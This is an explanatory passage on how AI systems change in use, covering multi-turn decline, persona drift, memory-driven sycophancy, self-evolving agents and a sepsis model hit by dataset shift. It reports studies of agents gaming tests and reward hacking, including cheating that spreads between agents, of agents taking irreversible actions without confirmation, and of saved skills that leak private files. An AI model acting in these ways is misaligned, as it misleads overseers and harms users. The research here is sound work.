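An update is the more likely cause. A floating model name can stay the same while the snapshot behind it changes, so an update is possible even though Kirgis and colleagues wrote that the version had stayed the same. On 3 October, OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's snapshot of 15 August with the one it had trained to recognise distress. The timing fits, although some of the "early October" runs could have taken place before the update. On OpenAI's own tests, the share of acceptable responses rose from 27.3% to 92.6% for conversations with signs of delusion, psychosis or mania, and from 50.7% to 97.6% for emotional reliance. The everyday improvement was smaller than these figures suggest because OpenAI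 built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly.

A test of factual knowledge would have shown almost none of the change. Accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of about 4,000 short factual questions, was 46% for the August snapshot and 44% for the October one.

### Why a growing conversation changes the answers

Because a language model predicts each reply from all the text before it, earlier turns act as evidence about what kind of conversation this is. If the model has already praised a user's theory ten times, more praise is a likely continuation. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) defines the resulting "belief shift" as a change in the probability of an answer:

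p(y | x, ∅) → p(y | x, c)

Here x is a question, y is an answer, ∅ means that nothing came before the question, and c is the accumulated context. The definition covers both deliberate persuasion and cases where the model has only been reading or doing research. Researchers can measure the shift by asking the same question in a new chat and at the end of a long one.

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, showed how much a model's own earlier answers can mislead it. They took tasks with complete instructions and revealed the instructions one piece at a time. In one example, a boy makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60, but only the last message adds that two melt every 15 minutes. A model that answers before that message will give three hours. The correct answer is five, because eight snowballs melt each hour, leaving a net gain of 12.

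Laban and colleagues tested 15 models on six kinds of task and found that performance fell by an average of 39% when the instructions were split across several messages. The models did almost as well as usual when they received all the pieces in a single message, so rewording the instructions did not cause the drop. The researchers ran each conversation ten times to separate a model's best performance from its consistency. The best results fell by only 16%, while the gap between the best and worst runs more than doubled. The models could usually still do the task, but they often made an early assumption, proposed a full solution and then relied on it too heavily.

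Repeating the instructions helped only partly. The table gives GPT-4o's average score on four of the tasks.

| How GPT-4o received the instructions | Score |
|---|---|
| All at once, in the original wording | 93.0 |
| All at once, as a list of pieces | 90.9 |
| One piece per message | 59.1 |
| One piece per message, repeating all earlier pieces each time | 65.3 |
| One piece per message, with a full summary at the end | 76.6 |

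Even with the full summary, GPT-4o did worse than when it had the same information at the start, presumably because its earlier attempts were still in the conversation. Laban and colleagues advise users whose conversation has gone wrong to start a new one and give all the information together. But the models' scores hardly changed when they translated a document a few sentences at a time, because they could translate each part without revising the rest.

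In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) attribute the drop in performance to a misunderstanding between user and model, not a loss of capability. They added a program that rewrote the user's messages as explicit instructions, and this recovered much of the lost performance. Their explanation is compatible with the small fall in best results that Laban and colleagues found. The same distinction between capability and behaviour mattered in the dispute over GPT-4.

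Standing instructions can also lose influence as a conversation grows. In a language model, a mechanism called attention determines how much each earlier token counts when the model predicts the next one. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) considers the simple case where every token gets equal attention. A 500-token system prompt then receives half of the attention in a conversation of 1,000 tokens, but only 2.5% in one of 20,000. Real models do not spread their attention equally, so these figures only illustrate the tendency. In the paper's experiments, the model followed the instructions better when they were given extra attention, but it also began to echo them in its answers.

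Tests of instruction-following fit this account. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Li and colleagues in which models departed significantly from their instructions within eight rounds of conversation. However, *Drift No More?* (2025) models drift as a process that levels off, with the model less faithful to its original goal than at the start.

### Drifting away from the assistant character

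Conversations about delusions go wrong more often than equally long ones about programming, so length cannot be the only cause. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, examined how subject matter affects the internal activity of three open models, Gemma 2, Qwen 3 and Llama 3.3. Developers train chat models to play a helpful assistant, but the models can also play many other characters. The researchers recorded each model's internal activity while it played hundreds of roles, such as a consultant, a ghost or a prophet. They then calculated the direction in that activity that separates the usual assistant from the average of the other roles. A model's position along this direction shows how close it is to its assistant character at a given moment.

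Other language models then played users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The tested models stayed close to the assistant during programming and writing tasks, but drifted well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. Distance from the assistant made harmful answers more likely, though it did not always lead to bad behaviour. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts.

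The user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far that position had moved since the previous reply. The drift therefore depended less on the length of the conversation than on what the user had just written, though that in turn depended on the earlier conversation. The drift could also reverse. After a user had persuaded Qwen to play a criminal, a series of ordinary practical questions moved it back towards the assistant persona, and it then refused a harmful request in half of the repeated runs.

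Lu and colleagues tested a way to limit the drift by adjusting the model's internal activity as it writes:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the model's activity at one layer, v is the assistant direction, ⟨h, v⟩ is the model's position along that direction, and τ is the lowest position allowed. If τ is 5 and the model has drifted to 2, the formula moves it back to 5, but a model already at 7 stays there. With suitable settings, this method cut harmful responses to prompts designed to change the model's character by nearly 60%, without lowering its scores on four ability tests. This is good evidence that the drift contributes to harmful answers, but the experiment covered only Qwen and Llama, and ChatGPT's models may behave differently.

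### What memory of a user adds

When a chatbot has stored notes about a user, even a new chat may not be a completely fresh start. Kirgis and colleagues used temporary chats and could not test this, but they suspected that memory makes the reinforcement of delusions worse. (Agents can also keep notes on their own work, which the next section covers.)

Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, measured the effect with real users. For two weeks, 38 US students used a chatbot based on GPT-4.1 Mini for their normal questions, asking an average of 90 each. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts, adapted from Reddit posts where readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. An answer counted as sycophantic if it gave no hint that the person had done something wrong. The models answered with no context,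 with a student's full conversation history, or with a short memory profile made from that history.

| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | Change with the conversation history | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
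| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

For three of the models, the short profile had a much larger effect than the whole history it came from. Jain and colleagues think the instruction to personalise the answer, which accompanied the profile, may matter more than the profile's contents. Giving the models the same instruction with an empty profile would help separate the two effects. The researchers also used their own method to create the profiles, so the results may not apply exactly to ChatGPT's memory feature.

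Some models became more sycophantic even when the added text contained nothing about the user. Unrelated conversations raised sycophancy by 15 points in Llama 4 Scout and 9 points in Gemini 2.5 Pro. The Llama result is less reliable because the researchers had to exclude more than half of these conversations for making the model write nonsense.

Memory can also affect how a model presents politics. The students rated how closely the model's explanations of political topics matched their own views. Context raised these ratings only when the model could accurately guess the student's views, and then by about 0.25 to 0.5 points on a four-point scale.

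Newer benchmarks are designed to identify which memories cause problems. *PersistBench* (2026) distinguishes stored beliefs, preferences tied to the user's identity, and claims of expertise. For example, if a profile records that the user is an expert, a model may repeat the user's mistaken opinion when asked a neutral question. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) tests whether a model uses, limits, updates or ignores a memory when it should.

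### Whether newer models do better

Newer models have improved most clearly in conversations about delusions and distress. *DelusionEval* (2026) scored Gemini 2.5 Pro at 59.8 for endorsing delusions and the later Gemini 3.1 Pro at 32.1, but the two models hardly differed on two of three measures of relationship-related behaviour. Scores for endorsing delusions varied at least as much between companies as between generations, with Claude Opus 4.7 at 12.3 and Grok 4.20 at 62.3.

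OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that the company's latest models at the time stayed over 95% reliable in a set of difficult long conversations. In May 2026, OpenAI introduced "safety summaries", short temporary notes that carry warning signs from one conversation to the next. Its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that the accompanying updates improved safe responses by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by 16% in long conversations about harming others. OpenAI did not give the underlying rates, so these percentages do not show how many unsafe responses remain.

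Keeman and Keeman found that GPT-5-mini was better than GPT-4o at recognising a crisis but worse at avoiding unsafe advice. One of the sharpest declines was in a scenario about panic attacks, where the score for safe advice fell from 9.68 to 7.64 out of 10.

Newer models still do worse when a task is spread over several messages. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) repeated the test on five models, giving them the instructions in pieces. On a scale from 0 to 1, performance fell by between 0.137 for OpenAI's Luna and 0.224 for Qwen, with GPT-4o falling by 0.193. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) found that leading models also did worse when users clarified, rejected or revised a request partway through, and that the decline could persist or deepen as the conversation continued.

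A better model's score can fall more during a conversation than a weaker one's. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) tested models on real patients' questions and their follow-ups. GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 for the first answer to 59.0 two turns later, while GPT-4o's fell from 58.2 to 50.2. This reduced GPT-5's lead from 17 points to about 9.

Records of real use are harder to interpret. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) analysed more than 14,000 health conversations from India, Brazil, Nigeria and Pakistan. The share rated high-risk rose with each main model from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 in all four countries; in India, it rose from 10.9% to 28.9%. But the newer models were used later, when people may have been bringing ChatGPT more serious problems. To reduce the effect of differences between users, the researchers looked at 240 people who had asked both GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 about their health. The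 high-risk share was still higher with GPT-5.1 (27.8% against 19.0%), but the same person may also ask riskier questions over time.

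## Agents that change through memory and contact with other agents

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps, using tools to edit files, run programs or search the web. Many agents keep records of their past work and read them before starting a new task. These records may contain notes, examples of successful solutions, rules, or small programs that the agent wrote for itself. An agent's behaviour can therefore change from week to week while its weights stay fixed.

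Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, write this as

y = π_θ([x; M(x)])

Here x is the new task, M is the memory, M(x) is the part the agent retrieves for this task, and y is what the agent does. π_θ is the model with weights θ. Training would change θ, but ordinary work changes only M. Two copies of an agent can therefore act differently on the same request because they did different work beforehand.

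### How a shortcut becomes a habit

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, followed a simulated customer-service agent for 100 rounds. Each round had the same steps:

1. A language model playing a customer describes a problem or asks about a policy.
2. The agent reads the request together with its memory, which lists how often each type of action has succeeded and gives examples of successes and failures.
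3. The agent chooses an action, such as explaining a policy or issuing a refund, and writes a reply.
4. Another language model scores the reply, and the software adds the score to the memory.

Every ten rounds, the researchers gave the agent ten test requests. Its behaviour was stable at first, then suddenly became much less safe at round 60. The logs showed that between rounds 50 and 60 the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. After that, it treated refunds as a way to get high ratings.

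Some invented numbers show why one lucky refund can matter so much.

| Point in time | Explanations with a high rating | Refunds with a high rating |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first refund | 30 of 50 (60%) | None tried |
| After one unreasonable refund | 30 of 50 (60%) | 1 of 1 (100%) |
| After ten more refunds | 30 of 50 (60%) | 11 of 11 (100%) |

After one refund earns a good rating, the agent has a perfect record with refunds, so it gives another. Customers like refunds whether or not they are due one, so the ratings stay high, and the agent stops giving explanations that might have earned good ratings too. The ratings don't account for the cost to the company. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task.

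### Four routes of change

Shao and colleagues distinguish four parts of an agent that can change as it learns from its work. Only changes to the model alter its weights.

| What changes | How | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The agent trains on tasks that it generates | Every model tested became less safe |
| Memory | The agent stores strategies from past programming tasks | Refusals of requests for malicious code fell from 99.4% to 54.4% |
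| Tools | The agent writes a tool for one task and reuses it in a riskier one | Eight models acted unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average |
| Workflow | Software rearranges the agent's steps to improve its programming scores | Refusals of requests for malicious code fell from 36.3% to 5.6% |

The workflow result is surprising because the new workflow looked harmless. The agent wrote three solutions independently and then selected one. When asked for malicious code, it tended to select the most detailed solution, which could also be the most harmful. The tools result has no "before" figure, so it measures a risk but not whether that risk changed.

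The prompt may partly explain why the agent refused less often after it gained a memory. Shao and colleagues gave the model the stored strategies and told it to use them to help complete its current task, and that instruction alone could discourage refusals. The share of successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%, a smaller change than the fall in refusals. When the researchers told the agent to treat its memories as references only, refusals recovered to 66.9%.

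### Harmless experience and newer models

Zhao and colleagues separated the effect of stored experience from that of a longer prompt. Their agents gathered experience only from harmless tasks, then received harmful requests to carry out in a web browser. In a control test, the researchers replaced the stored experience with extra instructions of the same length. The table shows how often the agents carried out the harmful requests.

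| Model | No stored experience | With stored experience | Extra instructions instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

The content of the memories mattered more than their length. Zhao and colleagues attribute the decline in safety to the agents' experience, which consists of ways to complete tasks and contains no examples of when to refuse. Adding memories of refusals made the agents safer but also made them refuse more harmless requests. Safety did not recover in runs of more than 800 steps.

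*The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem in newer models. During a minor clean-up, a user told the agent that it didn't need to keep asking for confirmation. The agent wrote a note about this, which the researchers gave to the same model in a new session with a high-stakes task, such as a simulated payment run of $1.2 million. Without notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 took irreversible actions without the necessary check less than 1% of the time. With notes, Sonnet 4.6 did so in 66% to 81% of runs and Opus 4.7 in 35% to 58%, depending on the type of task.

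Part of the problem arises when the agent writes the note. If H is the original conversation, m is the note, and sc( ) is the set of situations that each one covers, the note is too broad when

sc(m) \ sc(H) ≠ ∅

A note is broader than the user's instruction if it covers at least one situation that the instruction did not. For example, one agent wrote that its user "Does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions", although the user had been talking about a single chore. Of 599 notes, 93% were broader than the instruction behind them. Raw transcripts of the same conversations usually did less harm than notes but still did some, so an agent can also draw too broad a lesson from an accurate record.

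Liang and colleagues also had agents repair outdated software tests, which was the right thing to do in those cases. They then gave the agents problems from ImpossibleBench, a benchmark in which some tests contradict the task, so an agent can pass them only by cheating. After ten repair sessions, notes raised Opus 4.8's rate of cheating from 29% to 74%, but Sonnet 4.6's by only 4 percentage points. The rate for Fable 5, the strongest model tested, rose from 18% to 19%. Newer or stronger models are therefore not reliably more or less prone to the problem.

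Agents can also save procedures as reusable "skills". *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent for a script that sends private configuration files to an outside address, and has the agent save it as the standard setup. Much later, someone asks for the standard setup, and the agent installs the leaking script again.

Mao and colleagues tested 21 combinations of agent software and learning method, all with the same model, MiniMax-M2.7. They erased everything between tasks except the skills the agent had written, so any lasting change had to come from those skills. All 21 combinations saved unsafe skills, and 15 caused harm in a new session of harmless tasks. In one agent product, checking skills both when the agent wrote them and when it retrieved them reduced this harm from 21.3% to 4.0% of tasks.

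### How cheating spread between agents

Agents that work in teams can also pick up behaviour from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six commercial models and 20,111 agents. The agents worked on ImpossibleBench problems in which one test required a wrong answer. They were told not to write code just to satisfy a test, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task properly.

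When working alone, 7% of agents cheated. In teams of 4 and 16, agents could read a record of their teammates' code. The software labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

These two figures do not prove that seeing a cheat caused the cheating, because the cheats came from teammates working on the same problems. An especially tempting problem could have led to both the cheat in the record and the cheating that followed. So in later experiments, Vaid wrote the record himself, using real code from an earlier cheat, and changed one detail at a time.

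| Detail added | Cheating without it | Cheating with it |
|---|---|---|
| A line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 96% | 68% |
| A note that the test was known to be faulty | 95% | 81% |
| A warning from an honest teammate, when the cheat had no label | 64% | 21% |

Because the code stayed the same, the added detail must explain the difference. Vaid also registered the sample sizes and analyses before each experiment, which prevents a researcher from choosing the analysis with the most striking result. Language models classified each agent's code as a cheat or not, and were not told which condition the agent was in.

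The label seems to work as permission. With an empty record, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated after reading one sentence saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Without that sentence, only 4 of 68 team agents with an empty record cheated. But permission is not the whole explanation, since the record also showed agents a method that worked, and many copied cheats labelled "rejected".

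Vaid then placed one cheater in each of 12 networks of 256 agents, where every agent saw the code of six neighbours without labels. On the first problem, the share of agents who cheated grew from 11% to 30% in three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the others 2%. This comparison is weaker causal evidence than the experiments with labels, because Vaid controlled only the original cheater. Only 2 of 159 agents in teams of 256 cheated when the record was empty, so group size was not the reason. However, 14% cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, so cheating can start without an example to copy.

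The study is narrower than its total of 20,111 agents suggests. GPT-5.6 Luna accounted for 16,129 of them, and an agent that took part in several rounds counted once per round. An accepted cheat increased cheating in every OpenAI model tested, but Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw one. This difference may not hold elsewhere, since Vaid cites another 2026 study in which the earlier Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

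The habit did not always last. Within the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a new agent took over with only the earlier agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. On the networks' second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rules. Liang and colleagues found much stronger effects from notes, but with other models and other kinds of notes. Whether a habit carries over to a new conversation probably depends on what the agent writes down.

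### Fresh agents and long-running ones

Most of these experiments were designed to bring out the problem. Vaid's agents could not pass honestly, and Mao and colleagues made nine of every 21 tasks malicious. Shao and colleagues wrote the memories by hand for some tests, and one of their scoring prompts gave a sales agent high marks only for lying about the product. Liang and colleagues loaded every note automatically, whereas a deployed agent might never retrieve a given note. The percentages show how strong these effects can be, but not how often they occur in ordinary use.

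Evidence from real incidents is less clear. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a case in which unwanted behaviour seems to have spread among a group of agents through a message board, though agents probably found the board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat.

Long use can also make an agent less reliable, even without cheating or malicious requests. In *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026) tested ten memory systems with several GPT and Claude models over 50 simulated sessions and found four kinds of decline.

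| Kind of decline | What was measured | Range across systems and models |
|---|---|---|
| Details disappear when the agent summarises its memory | Share of facts lost | 0% to 97% |
| Similar entries crowd out the right one | Fall in accuracy | 3 to 59 points |
| The agent uses an old value after a change | Share of out-of-date answers | 4% to 87% |
| A new model takes over the memory | Extra loss of stored facts | −21 to 64 points |

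The ranges are wide, so a result for one memory system is weak evidence about another. Many errors were also hard to notice because the agent answered fluently but gave the wrong value. For the last row, Zhu and colleagues replaced the model at session 30, and in some cases the new model discarded facts that the old one had kept.

A test of a fresh agent measures its behaviour when M is empty. It can reveal faults in the model and its initial instructions, but it cannot establish limits on how the agent will behave after weeks of work. Even a test of a running agent can go out of date quickly. The customer-service agent that Shao and colleagues studied would have passed a test at round 50 and failed it at round 60.

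A more informative test would give the same tasks to an agent with a copy of a running agent's memory and to one with an empty memory, several times each and on the same day. Since the model and servers would be the same, a consistent difference would come from the stored experience. *MemEvoBench* (2026) includes such a comparison with an artificial memory, and unsafe answers fell substantially when the researchers removed it. Existing benchmarks rarely cover everything that builds up in real use. According to *Always-On Agents* (2026), even those closest to deployment reset identity and consent after every task, so they cannot test whether an agent still acts on a permission its user has withdrawn.

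Removing a bad memory may not undo its effects, because the agent may already have used it to write a rule or a tool. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 683 papers and found little evidence on whether such repairs last once the agent starts learning again.

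## A hospital warning system when its patients changed

In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off an AI system that warned staff about possible sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Nurses had reported too many alerts. Agents can change because of what they store, but an unchanged predictive model can also go wrong when the patients it is used on change.

The model came from Epic Systems, a maker of electronic health records, and many US hospitals used it. In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) attribute the false alarms to COVID-19, which changed the hospital's mix of patients and "fundamentally altered the relationship between fevers and bacterial sepsis", because many patients now had a fever from a virus. One of them chaired the committee that switched the system off, so the letter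 is a first-hand account, but it contains no figures.

### Alerts in 24 hospitals

In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted the alerts that Epic's model generated in four health systems, including Michigan's, between November 2019 and April 2020. Each patient could trigger at most one alert a day.

| Week, counted from the first COVID-19 case | Patients in hospital per day | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
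|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| Two weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| Three weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| Five weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Part of the increase in the last column occurred because hospitals cancelled planned operations, so the patients who remained were sicker on average. But even if none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert, the original 953 alerts among 6,634 patients would give a share of only 14%. The rest of the rise to 21% came from 410 additional alerts a day.

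Those additional alerts could have been correct, since COVID-19 made many people dangerously ill. Wong and colleagues found that nurses were dealing with many more alerts, but they did not measure the model's accuracy, so we can't tell from their count whether a larger share of the alerts was false. They say only that dataset shift could have caused the increase. Even correct alerts could have been unhelpful, because hospitals had designed their response for bacterial sepsis.

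The algorithm performed poorly even before the pandemic. It missed two thirds of sepsis cases in data from almost 40,000 hospital stays in 2018 and 2019, according to Digital Health Insights' *Predictive models need monitoring to avoid dataset shifts*.

### Two forms of dataset shift

A predictive model takes inputs x, such as a patient's age and temperature, and estimates the chance of an outcome y, such as sepsis. How often each combination of inputs and outcome occurs depends on two things:

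P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x)

P(x) describes how common each kind of patient is, and P(y | x) is the chance of outcome y for a patient with inputs x. Either can change without the other changing.

A hospital merger can change P(x). In an example from Finlayson and colleagues, an urban hospital acquires doctors' practices in a rural area and starts admitting a different population. Rural and urban patients with identical records may still have the same risk.

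A new laboratory test can change P(y | x). Doctors measure troponin, a protein in the blood, to diagnose heart attacks. The *Supplement to "The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence"* explains that older tests were rarely positive except during a heart attack, but newer, more sensitive ones can be positive in various other situations. A model trained on results from the old tests would overestimate how likely a heart attack is when a new test is positive.

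The two changes affect a warning system differently. A hypothetical example is a crude system that raises an alert for every patient with a fever. The example's numbers are invented and refer to 1,000 patients.

| | Before | Fever becomes more common | Fever becomes a weaker sign of sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a fever, all of whom trigger alerts | 100 | 300 | 100 |
| Chance of sepsis for a patient with a fever | 30% | 30% | 10% |
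| Correct alerts | 30 | 90 | 10 |
| False alerts | 70 | 210 | 90 |

When fever becomes more common, staff get three times as many false alerts, although each alert is as reliable as before. When fever becomes a weaker sign of sepsis, the number of alerts stays at 100, but the number of correct ones falls by two thirds. Counting alerts would reveal only the first change, which is in P(x). Both changes probably happened together in spring 2020.

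Some shifts come from the hospital's own software. The supplement describes a model that predicted deaths in intensive care and suddenly became less accurate when the hospital replaced its data system. The new system recorded the same measurements slightly differently.

### Comparing the inputs

Inputs are the quickest thing to monitor, because they are available as soon as a patient arrives. The population stability index (PSI) is a common way to compare them with the training data. An analyst sorts patients into groups and calculates

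PSI = Σ (aᵢ − eᵢ) × ln(aᵢ / eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the share of patients in group i in the training data, aᵢ is that group's share now, ln is the natural logarithm, and Σ means adding up the results for all groups. If no group's share has changed, the PSI is zero. Any change in a group's share, up or down, adds a positive amount. The table shows the calculation for an invented example with three age groups.

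| Age group | Share in the training data | Share now | Calculation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 30% | 15% | −0.15 × ln(0.15 / 0.30) | 0.10 |
| 40 to 64 | 40% | 30% | −0.10 × ln(0.30 / 0.40) | 0.03 |
| 65 and over | 30% | 55% | 0.25 × ln(0.55 / 0.30) | 0.15 |
| **Total** | 100% | 100% | | **0.28** |

A common rule of thumb treats a PSI below 0.1 as a minor change and one above 0.25 as a large change, so this result would set off an alarm. The rule doesn't account for the number of patients, and chance alone can produce a high PSI on a small ward. Comparing two ordinary months first would show how much PSI normally varies, as null tests do for language models.

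The alarm can go off even when the predictions have not become worse. Suppose the model predicts a sepsis risk of 2% for the youngest group, 4% for the middle group and 8% for the oldest, and that these predictions matched the actual rates in the training data.

| | Training data | More older patients, same risk at each age | Same ages, doubled risk for the oldest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSI for age | 0 | 0.28 | 0 |
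| Average predicted risk | 4.6% | 5.9% | 4.6% |
| Patients who get sepsis | 4.6% | 5.9% | 7.0% |

When the hospital has more older patients, the PSI is high but the predictions are still right. When the risk for the oldest group doubles instead, the PSI is zero even though the model now badly underestimates that risk.

An input alarm is still a good reason to investigate, because a model may be less accurate for patients who were rare in its training data. The supplement cites an algorithm for predicting the course of rheumatoid arthritis that scored 0.91 at a university hospital but 0.74 at a public hospital for poorer patients. This score is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen patient with the outcome above a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

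### Tracking calibration and errors

To find out whether predictions have become worse, a hospital has to compare them with what happened to the patients. One check is calibration, which is how closely the predicted risks match how often the outcome occurs. For example, if a model is well calibrated, about 10 of every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 10% will have the outcome. Calibration can deteriorate while the model still ranks patients in the right order. Staff may then know who is most at risk but not how high the risk is, and an alert threshold based on the old risks will no longer be suitable.

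The hospital should also count missed cases and false alarms separately. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* trained a sepsis model on intensive care patients from 2008 to 2010 and applied it to patients from 2017 to 2019. The model's performance declined. In a group of 100 patients, 11 of them with sepsis, the decline would mean one more missed case and seven more false alarms than before. It happened before the pandemic, and no sudden event drew attention to it.

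A model can raise many false alarms without having deteriorated. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) evaluated a model on 31,951 hospital stays, of which 3.3% involved sepsis. The model flagged 62% of the sepsis cases and correctly raised no alert for 87.6% of the other stays. It still raised about six false alerts for every correct one, because so few stays involved sepsis. If sepsis became twice as common and those two rates stayed the same, there would be only about three false alerts for every correct one, even though the model would be no better at telling which patients had sepsis.

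### When outcomes arrive late

Confirming an outcome can take days or months, and the delay can distort the figures. In the 2026 study, half of the stays without sepsis lasted less than five hours, while half of those with sepsis lasted almost a week or longer. If a hospital counted only patients who had already gone home, its early figures would include too few sepsis cases, and too many of the alerts would appear to be false. The hospital can avoid this by grouping patients by admission date and waiting until everyone in a group has had the same length of follow-up.

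In the meantime, staff can check a sample of records by hand and watch for sudden changes in the inputs or the number of alerts. Reports from clinicians can be faster than any of these checks, and nurses' complaints led Michigan to act. Finlayson and colleagues therefore recommend making it easy for clinicians to report concerns and telling them what happened as a result.

Even a confirmed outcome may change meaning from year to year. The supplement cites a study of sepsis diagnoses before and after the US introduced new billing codes. Recorded cases of severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold almost immediately, while reported deaths among these patients fell. This suggests hospitals had begun to record milder cases. A model tested against the billing records could seem to miss far more patients, even if the patients were the same as before.

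### When an alert prevents the outcome

The better doctors treat the patients a model flags, the less accurate the model can appear, because the cases they prevent look like false alarms in the records. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would develop septic shock (a dangerous drop in blood pressure) without early treatment. Doctors treat all 100 and prevent 30 of the 40 cases. The records then show only 10 cases of shock, so 90 of the alerts look false, although only 60 were.

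If the developer retrains the model on these records, the model may learn that such patients are at low risk and stop flagging them. Doctors would then treat them later, and the shock cases would return. The problem is smaller when the outcome is sepsis that began before the alert, because treatment cannot prevent that diagnosis, and greater for later outcomes such as shock or death.

The supplement cites a study of a similar effect on a larger scale. A heart disease model's predictions drifted away from patients' actual risk, most likely because more people were taking statins, which lower cholesterol. Statin use had spread for many reasons, so the model's predictions may not have caused the change.

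Feedback can also work in the opposite direction. Some models treat a doctor's order for a test as a sign of danger, and according to the supplement, routine bundles of tests can inflate patients' scores. If a sepsis alert prompts staff to order such a bundle, the patient's score may rise further even though the patient's condition hasn't changed.

Hospitals can measure a model without this feedback by running it silently, so that staff do not see its predictions. Finlayson and colleagues suggest doing this before introducing a model in a new setting. Once the alerts are in use, a hospital could withhold a random few and compare the results, but some patients would then miss a warning that the hospital believes helps them. It could instead estimate what would have happened without treatment, but the estimate depends on knowing why doctors treated some patients and not others.

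### Risks of retraining

Retraining on recent data often makes sense as a remedy for dataset shift when the link between inputs and outcomes has changed permanently. But a model retrained on patients from April 2020 could have become inaccurate again once planned operations resumed. Retraining also reproduces any faults in the new records, including the effects of billing rules and of the model's own alerts.

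Like any update, retraining can cause regressions, and staff may have to relearn what a given score means. A hospital can reduce these risks by testing the new version silently alongside the old one and keeping the old one ready for a rollback.

Recent inputs without outcomes may not be enough to update a model. Another method tested in the study of intensive care patients added data from 1,500 patients from 2017 to 2019, without their outcomes, to training data from 2008 to 2016. The resulting model missed about as many sepsis cases as one trained on the older data alone.

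Sometimes a smaller repair works better. When a new data system disrupted the intensive care model, researchers restored its performance by changing how they prepared its inputs. If only the frequency of a disease has changed, recalibrating the predicted risks may be enough. In an emergency, a hospital can switch the model off, as Michigan did.

### US rules on changes to medical AI

Medical device manufacturers in the United States may need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to change a product already on sale. A predetermined change control plan lets them get permission for certain changes in advance. Section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which is already in effect, authorizes these plans, and the FDA's current guidance on them is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

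A plan describes the intended changes, explains how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce them, and assesses their likely effects. The FDA reviews it together with the application to sell the device. For example, a company might plan to retrain a sepsis model every year on the same kinds of input, and to release the new version only if it misses no more cases than the old one. If the FDA approved the plan, the company would not need to apply again each year. According to McDermott Will & Emery's *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices*, the manufacturer may make only the changes in the plan, and must make them in the way it describes. (A later section covers European rules on changed systems.)

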